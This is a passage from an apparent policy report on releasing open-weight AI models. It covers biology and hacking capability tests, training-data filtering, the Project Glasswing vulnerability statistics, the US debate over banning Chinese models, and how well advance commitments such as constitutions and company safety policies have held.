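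Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold and rated below "High" danger in both fields. The modified gpt-oss might have slightly increased what open models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI concluded that the added risk was small, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

Few attackers could match the researchers' resources, so the test was demanding for its time. But OpenAI was judging its own product and had an interest in the outcome. The finding also depends on gpt-oss having been weaker than models already on the market, and the same test on an open model at the frontier could give a very different result. Methods of improving a model also keep advancing after its release, so even a careful test can miss what someone will be able to do with the same weights two years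 later.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's safeguards can't give it a capability it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

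The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computing, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

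This is a large effect, and Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences now available. By contrast, they report that methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something often hide the knowledge without removing it, so a little further training can bring it back.

Filtering has several limits, however:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. A user with the right documents, or a model that can search for them, gets around part of the protection.
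- Researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities, so they can't be sure what to remove.
- Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary science around them.
- The filter also removes knowledge that defenders could use. A laboratory that develops vaccines may need some of the same biology as an attacker.

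In 2026, the technology company AE Studio and Anthropic worked on a modular training method that could ease the last problem. Developers train selected capabilities into separate parts of a model and can withhold those parts when they publish the rest. In principle, a vetted laboratory could receive the full model while the public downloaded one without the dangerous module. Tse and colleagues caution that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale. The method would also have to handle overlapping skills, because a model that is good at ordinary biology may need only a little of what the withheld module contained to gain the dangerous capability.

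Hacking is probably harder to separate than biology, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro provides some evidence. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not push the limits of what is freely available. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

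| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3. This was a weaker intervention than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the cuts could affect only what it learned in that later training, not what Kimi K3 already knew about hacking. The additional practice at general coding probably also made the model better at exploits.

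AISI has since tested the released model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, in three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The cuts may have made Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, but it still outperformed all previous open models.

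### Beginners in the laboratory

Tests of a model on its own can't show whether a person with little training could use its advice. This matters most in biology, where the work involves handling cells and equipment, and written instructions leave out much of what an experienced worker knows.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 beginners. They worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The results were:

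- Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core procedure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).
- People with AI succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. None of these differences was statistically significant.
- When the researchers combined the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so it included both a small harm and a large benefit.

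The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 AI models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. With only nine completions, a rough calculation puts AI's effect on the completion rate between a decrease of 9 percentage points and an increase of 6. AI could therefore have nearly doubled the rate, from 6.6% to about 12.6%, without the trial reliably detecting it.

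AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval: 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, beginners with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The contrast suggests that beginners mainly lack manual skill, or the ability to tell what has gone wrong when an experiment fails, and that better answers to written questions don't make up for this.

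Both studies used models that are now well behind the frontier, so their results may understate what beginners could do with today's models. They also compared having AI with not having it, and neither measured the effect of publishing one more model's weights when people already have many.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Publishing a model with a dangerous ability adds little risk if anyone can already get the same help from a search engine, a textbook or an older open model.

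Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026. The nonprofit Concordia AI wrote it together with Z.ai, which had released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework, according to The Next Web. They use marginal risk to decide how much checking a release needs:

- A model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.
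- A model level with the frontier needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance.
- A model well below the frontier needs only simplified tests and self-regulation by developers and users.

A separate step sorts releases into zones. In the green zone, developers publish the weights. In the yellow zone, they release the model in stages or restrict who can have it, and in the red zone, they suspend the release. The zone depends on what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could absorb the harm. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, Tse and colleagues want lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

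The comparison with the closed frontier is questionable, because an attacker cares about the best model that will actually help. By that comparison, Kimi K3 would seem to qualify for light checks on hacking, since it was well below the frontier at its release. But the leading American models had safeguards against hacking requests, so for an attacker who couldn't get past them, the right comparison was GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and every other earlier open model.

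Whether a new open model seems to add anything can also depend on the test. On Moonshot's exploit test, DeepSeek's open model already scored higher than the released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Kimi seemed to add nothing. Without the cuts, Kimi would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model. On AISI's networks, the released Kimi performed better than any earlier open model.

Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose existing tools create a 2% annual chance of a serious attack, and a new model raises it to 2.1%. The developer can fairly call that a small change, but the next developer starts from 2.1% and raises the risk by another twentieth. If every release does the same, the chance is above 4% after fifteen releases, although no single developer has added much. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

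Marginal reasoning applies to benefits as well as risks. If a release adds little risk because similar models are already available, it probably also does little to spread power. The releases that do the most to spread power give people something they couldn't get before, and their marginal risk is also the most uncertain.

### Attackers and defenders outside the laboratory

Laboratory tests can show that a model would make an attempt at mass harm easier. They can't determine *p* in the earlier misuse formula, the annual chance that one holder causes a catastrophe, because *p* also depends on motives, money, access to materials and fear of arrest.

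The tests also leave out most of the defence. A company under attack may notice an intruder, disconnect its machines or restore its data from a backup, and a health service may contain an outbreak. Defenders use open models too. The Next Web notes that Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more.

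Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They disagree about how quickly defenders put new tools to use, which is the rate *r* in Commey's model of withholding. To estimate *r*, researchers would need records of how long real organisations take to find and fix their weaknesses, which better tests of the models wouldn't provide.

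## Observed cases: restricted and open releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to a group of about 50 organisations. The restricted release seems to have helped most where companies could fix their own software. By November, open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. In July, Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K3, which set off a dispute in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese models.

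### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched its restricted programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners: the cloud and software companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered participants up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

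Anthropic expected similar skills to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, and wanted defenders to find the flaws in important software first. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. In Linux, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

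*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, after several weeks of work with its partners, software maintainers and the US government. In October it moved the members into a new programme with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply. Anthropic had suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this work, but six months later Anthropic was still running the programme itself.

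### What defenders fixed

Companies in the programme could change their own code as soon as they found a flaw in it. An update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic did not say how many of the more than 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

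For open-source software, Anthropic scanned the code itself and reported the flaws to the people who maintain it. The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps had these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

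Not all the flaws in the last two rows went through the review. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything at once. Anthropic and the security firms had not yet reported many confirmed flaws because they lacked the staff.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the difference to two ways of counting. The 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. Cornelißen also points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their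 own products.

The choice of count also affects whether progress seems to have stalled. Garrity's count rose by only 15 between early September and early November, but the dashboard figure rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers were still fixing flaws, though much more slowly than Anthropic was finding them.

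Some of the reports had little value. By September, among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were confirmed as minor. False reports take up time that maintainers could spend on real ones. As early as May, some maintainers were asking Anthropic to slow down.

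The May update gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. At that point, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the average covers only patched flaws. Many of the reports were still recent, but even by November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of flaws of all severities.

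Companies using a less capable model patched flaws faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a service for checking an organisation's own code, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. The flaws may differ in severity, but Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. Having people who can change the software may therefore matter more to defenders than having the most capable model.

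### Whether the head start helped

The number of newly published software flaws more than doubled in 2026. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs, as entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws are known (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A separate tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what his company is seeing.

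VulnCheck traced 442 of the year's catalogue entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the total, although the catalogue may also include flaws that partners found in their own products without crediting Anthropic. People therefore seem to have done most of the searching with other tools. Keeping Mythos Preview private didn't prevent a surge in newly discovered flaws. The surge had already begun, and releasing the model would have added to it.

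Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the year's flaws, a share that VulnCheck reports has been stable. Because the number of new flaws doubled, roughly twice as many were exploited. Google's threat researchers, using a much narrower count, found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The monthly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds.

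Attackers were about as likely to exploit flaws found with AI as any others. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identifies 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of the year, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. By November, they had exploited two of the 442 flaws linked to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the average rate.

Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if the head start had let maintainers patch many of the flaws before attackers learned of them. It could also be low because the flaws were too new or too minor to be useful to attackers. The catalogue contains only published flaws, so it can't show whether anyone else has found some of the thousands still waiting for a patch, or how many.

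There is some evidence that other people are finding the same flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November, though some may be repeats within Anthropic's own list. Garrity had warned that other researchers would find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, and 18 of the flaws revealed by September had been patched before Anthropic reported them. If well-meaning researchers often find the same flaws independently, attackers with similar tools probably can too, and the head start loses value with each month of delay.

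A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was. Google's researchers think attackers may now be using AI to make these comparisons, because this is easier than discovering new flaws. After an AI agent run by a security company found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven. Among the exploited flaws that VulnCheck tracks, the median time between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Organisations that are slow to install updates may therefore be worse off when researchers find and patch more flaws.

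Going by Anthropic's September assessment of GLM-5.3, the head start over open models lasted about five months. Commey's model of withholding, described earlier, can be used to estimate who could benefit from a head start of that length. If adversaries find a substitute at Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, defenders who need a month on average to protect themselves have a 92% chance of doing so before adversaries find one or the five months end. For defenders who need two years on average, the chance is 16%. These waiting times are invented, but a browser maker with its own engineers is probably much closer to the first, and a neglected open-source library or a hospital with old machines to the second.

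The head start probably helped defenders, but mainly those who already had good security teams. Nobody can say how many attacks it prevented, because that would require knowing what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

### Shared use under one company's control

Some commentators saw Project Glasswing as an early case of the exclusive access that Forethought had warned about. One company had an unusually powerful hacking tool. It chose who else could use it, set the terms of their access, and decided when to tell software makers about the flaws it had found.

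By the definition used here, access to Mythos Preview wasn't exclusive once about 50 organisations had it. They included Google, which develops rival models, and several of the largest security companies. If someone at Anthropic had tried to use the model against American companies, many of the likely targets could have used it to look for their own weak points. Britain's AISI had also tested the model, so at least one public body knew what it could do.

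The partners could use the model, but Anthropic kept the weights and could run as many copies as its chips allowed, without safeguards if it chose. All eleven named partners were based in the United States, and none was a court, legislature or regulator. The arrangement therefore gave companies a better chance of protecting themselves but did little to help anyone supervise Anthropic.

Access also depended on the US government. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the White House raised a security vulnerability in the summer and that Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Export controls then forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that the company restored Mythos 5 "for a set of US organizations" once the government approved.

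The controls may have been justified, but a government that wanted to disarm its opponents could impose the same ones. Shared access to a closed model is weakest as a check on power when the danger comes from the developer or the government that regulates it.

### Washington considers a ban

Kimi K3 alarmed officials in Washington partly because nobody can switch it off in this way. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, based on its powers to protect domestic supply chains. Another proposal would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped these efforts, but some of those officials had left by July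 2026.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of web-interface coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), and it was much cheaper. Within days, some officials were again pushing for a ban on Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce. A government can order cloud companies to stop offering a model, but it can't easily find every private copy.

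By 24 July the administration had narrowed its position. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model by distillation. This position would let the government punish particular Chinese companies while leaving American businesses free to use open models.

Notebookcheck reports that a Moonshot employee disputed the accusation. The employee argued that Fable had become public on 1 July, only 15 days before Kimi K3 appeared, which left little time to collect Fable's answers and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis's figures, given earlier, imply that Anthropic first released Fable around 9 June, so Moonshot may have had about five weeks, although Fable was probably offline for much of that time. The company itself neither confirmed nor denied the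 accusation.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* confirms. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which appeared after the release, describes Washington as still weighing restrictions on Chinese models. By then a ban could have slowed law-abiding American companies' use of Kimi K3, but it could no longer have kept the model from anyone determined to have it.

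### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, urged the government not to restrict open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, and Microsoft hosts the text. More than 200 companies and other organisations eventually signed, including eight of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners. These eight had accepted restricted access to one dangerous model but evidently didn't want such restrictions to become the general rule.

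The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, for two main reasons. First, relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because outsiders may not notice when one fails or is breached. Second, if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to find weaknesses and respond.

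Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also thinks a ban would miss the criminals and terrorists he worries about, because it would restrict legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to include them.

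Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build better AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes its models. The most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services.

His lesser fear is misuse. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are released, and he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He expects that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending a population would take years even in the best case, as it did with Covid vaccines.

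The events of 2026 support the signatories' point about single points of failure. When export controls took Anthropic's models offline, their users all lost access at once, while anyone who had downloaded an open model could have kept working. But users of an open model still rely on a single company for the next version. Kimi K3's users can keep its weights permanently, but they will stay within three or four months of the frontier only if somebody keeps publishing new weights.

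The claim that open weights would help defenders is only half right. Glasswing's results suggest that better models help organisations that can fix what they find. Many such organisations weren't among the chosen 50 or even the later 200, and open weights would reach them. Open-source software, though, had too few people to check reports and write patches. More copies of the model would have lengthened the queue of reports, unless the models also took over some of that work.

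Amodei's claim about biology concerns future models, and the evidence so far is mixed. In the trial described earlier, AI models from mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. But his point about timing doesn't depend on that trial. Vaccines take much longer than patches, so misjudging a release would do far more harm in biology than in hacking. He proposes mandatory testing of each model before release, with the same rules for open and closed models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly proposes that any model must pass safety tests before companies can sell or offer it in the United States.

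American tests would have limited effect on a model that a Chinese company publishes from China. Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global, and hopes China will cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Until it does, the developer and the Chinese government will decide how a model like Kimi K3 is released.

The two sides also worry about different leaders. Amodei wants to stop an authoritarian state from gaining a decisive advantage, and Anthropic's Glasswing announcement calls for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead". The signatories are more concerned that a few American companies will control the technology. A larger American lead would reduce the first danger but increase the second, unless something else restrained American companies and officials.

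### Who would profit

Both sides argued for policies that would help their own businesses. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones take customers from it. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business. The measures Amodei does support would also help Anthropic, since action against distillation would make its models harder to copy and chip controls would slow its Chinese rivals.

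Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for the same purpose. Many of the smaller signatories build products on models they get for free. Google's and OpenAI's decisions to sign are harder to explain, because both companies also sell closed models. They did not sign at first but did so over the weekend after the letter appeared, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer that hadn't signed.

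The signatories may have given up little by signing. The letter asks the government for restraint and for investment in shared computing and data, but it doesn't commit any signatory to publish its best model. Not all closed developers seem to have opposed restrictions in private. Lawfare cites an anonymous Axios source close to the administration who claimed that leading AI companies or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open models. The source didn't name the companies.

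These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to trust each side's predictions less than its admissions. The signatories' concession that open releases are irreversible therefore deserves some weight, as does the Anthropic chief executive's opposition to a ban that would have brought his company more customers.

### A few decisions behind the spread

In 2026 the diffusion of AI capability depended on a small number of companies and states, although supporters sometimes describe it as happening by itself unless a government interferes. The best open models came from a few Chinese developers, each of which could have stopped publishing at any time. American companies chose to sell their best public models to almost anyone, which may have made distillation possible.

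Chip controls also affect how widely AI capability spreads, sometimes in the opposite direction from what their supporters expect. Amodei argues that China can't overtake the United States without American chips because it can make only a limited number of its own. But DW reports that Chinese companies responded to the shortage of advanced chips by concentrating on open models that were "good enough". If that account is right, the controls kept China further behind the frontier but encouraged its companies to release their models openly. Tighter controls would probably also slow the development of those open models, which would affect users who have no connection to the Chinese state.

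Action against distillation would have a similar effect. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. A successful crackdown would therefore widen the capability gap for everyone who relies on Chinese open models. The signatories instead want the law to address unlawful copying without restricting distillation in general, since developers routinely use it to improve and test models.

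China may also restrict the spread of AI. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so Kimi K3 would presumably stay free to use. The draft also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, but officials could still refuse a licence. The Chinese government could therefore gain a way to stop the next open model before its release.

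On Raschka's index, the best American open model is about twice as far behind the frontier as the best Chinese one. At the current doubling time, losing access to new Chinese models would likely soon raise the leader's advantage over users of open models from a factor of about 1.8 to about 3.

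## Case records: how checks adopted in advance have fared

Rules that bind powerful people in advance often fail, even when they are part of a constitution. Half of national constitutions since 1789 lasted no more than about 18 years, and two-thirds of attempts to get around presidential term limits since 2000 succeeded. AI companies have also dropped promises about safety and weapons, but a company could withdraw most of those promises on its own. The checks that held usually had an outside enforcer whom the powerful person or company couldn't yet safely ignore.

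### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions that independent states adopted between 1789 and 2006. By 2006, states had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82. The average lifespan was 17 years, ranging from 32 in Western Europe to about 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. About 7% of constitutions didn't last two years, and only 19% were expected to last 50.

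One explanation is that most constitutions end because a president or prime minister wants more power than the text allows. That leader can accept the limits, change the text or its interpretation through the permitted procedure, or discard the constitution. The choice depends on how likely others are to enforce the limits and how hard the text is to amend. Wars, coups and other crises strengthen the temptation.

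Ease of amendment had the clearest effect of any design feature. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. Constitutions also lasted longer where a court could review laws, and, in democracies only, where the public or an elected convention had ratified the text.

The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years, and that Ginsburg and Melton credit the survival of Norway's to how easily its parliament can amend it. The American constitution has lasted despite being hard to amend. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), which they co-wrote, compares it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 although she smoked until she was 117.

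These results seem to count against entrenchment, since leaders tend to discard rules they can't amend. But the dataset tracks whether a constitution survived, and a rule meant to stop a particular person should be judged by whether it stopped them. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their constitutions amended so that they could run again, and the dataset counts those constitutions as survivors. Mexico has kept its limit of one presidential term since 1917, and no president has got round it.

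The data suggest entrenching only some provisions. Rules about AI contain many technical details that will go out of date within a year or two, and making those hard to change would give everyone a reason to abandon the whole arrangement. The few provisions about who may control a powerful model, and who can overrule the people who do, are better candidates for entrenchment.

A check on AI might need to last only a few years, until other developers have caught up or stronger institutions exist. If half of all constitutions fail within 18 years and the annual risk is constant, about 11% of those in force fail within any three years. The risk for a check on AI may be higher, because a sudden lead in AI would be the kind of shock that makes leaders break constitutions.

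### Presidents who tried to stay

In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) identified 234 occasions between 2000 and 2018, in 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term was due to expire, and found 60 attempts to evade the limit. They estimated that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded.

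| Main method | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Get courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor whom the president controls | 6 | 33% |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |
| All methods | 60 | 67% |

None of these leaders simply ignored the limit. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because anyone can count the years a president has served, so an open violation gives opponents something obvious to unite against. Vague rights are easier to ignore. The Chinese government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without amending it, but it removed the presidential term limit in 2018, five years before Xi Jinping's second term ended.

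Popular resistance stopped most of the failed attempts to evade presidential term limits. In Burkina Faso, protesters burned down the parliament. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba's supporters had a bill ready, but he dropped it the day before it was due in parliament because he realised it might lose. Resistance worked best when it united groups with little else in common, such as opposition parties, students, trade unions, businesses and clergy. This matches Weingast's theory that a constitution works by helping citizens coordinate.

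Courts did much worse. Colombia's Constitutional Court, which prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, was the only national court that stopped an attempt to evade term limits. Niger's court tried and failed. Courts played some part in 30% of the successful evasions, about 12 cases, usually by approving what the president wanted.

These figures probably understate the effect of courts and voters, because the data can't identify presidents who wanted to stay but never tried because they expected to fail. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton, 2011) found that leaders in established democracies observe term limits "with remarkable frequency". Even so, the most effective check in the sample was large numbers of people refusing to go along, the check that automated soldiers and officials would weaken most.

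### Promises that a company can withdraw

In June 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Thousands of employees had protested against the company's work on a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google had decided not to renew the contract. But the employees had no formal power over the list, and Google could change it without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

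Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, after nearly seven years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Google kept general commitments to human oversight and international law, but breaches of these are much harder to detect than breaches of a promise not to build weapons.

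Anthropic made a more detailed promise in September 2023, when it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. The company committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Anthropic left the safeguards for the most advanced levels largely undefined, intending to work them out later.

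Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy on 24 February 2026, after 29 months. It gave three main reasons:

- Its models had come close to some thresholds, but the tests couldn't establish whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, while a laboratory trial took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time it ended.
- The federal government had done little about AI safety and was giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
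- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most advanced models. The research organisation RAND had judged that the security needed to stop the most capable states was not currently possible.

Competition was also a reason. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member described the new policy as more flexible than tying the company to the mast. The image suits entrenchment, since Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens later.

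In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The timing supports them to some extent. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels, so it dropped the promise before keeping it could become burdensome. By the autumn, Cotra thought the company had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. But the timing would also make sense if Anthropic had honestly concluded that it couldn't do what it had promised.

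Anthropic's policy was never an entrenched rule. The 2026 policy's changelog and Anthropic's list of versions show at least eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. A binding law would also face the first problem Anthropic listed, which is that Anthropic itself couldn't tell whether its models had reached a dangerous level. Outsiders would then have no clear violation to rally against, as they would if a president stayed past two terms.

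Some of what the policy started has outlasted the promise. Anthropic still uses the protections against biological and chemical misuse that it activated in May 2025. It now publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. California, New York and the European Union then began to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks, and Anthropic can't escape those requirements by revising its own policy.

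### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI tried to bind itself through its ownership structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, and in 2019 it created a company to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, could dismiss its chief executive and owed its duty to the mission. OpenAI also capped how much investors could earn, with any returns above the cap going to the nonprofit.

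OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, using its main power. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had a clear legal right to act, but it hadn't persuaded the people whose cooperation it needed. Their mass refusal defeated a legitimate check on a leader, though the same tactic can also stop an illegitimate leader.

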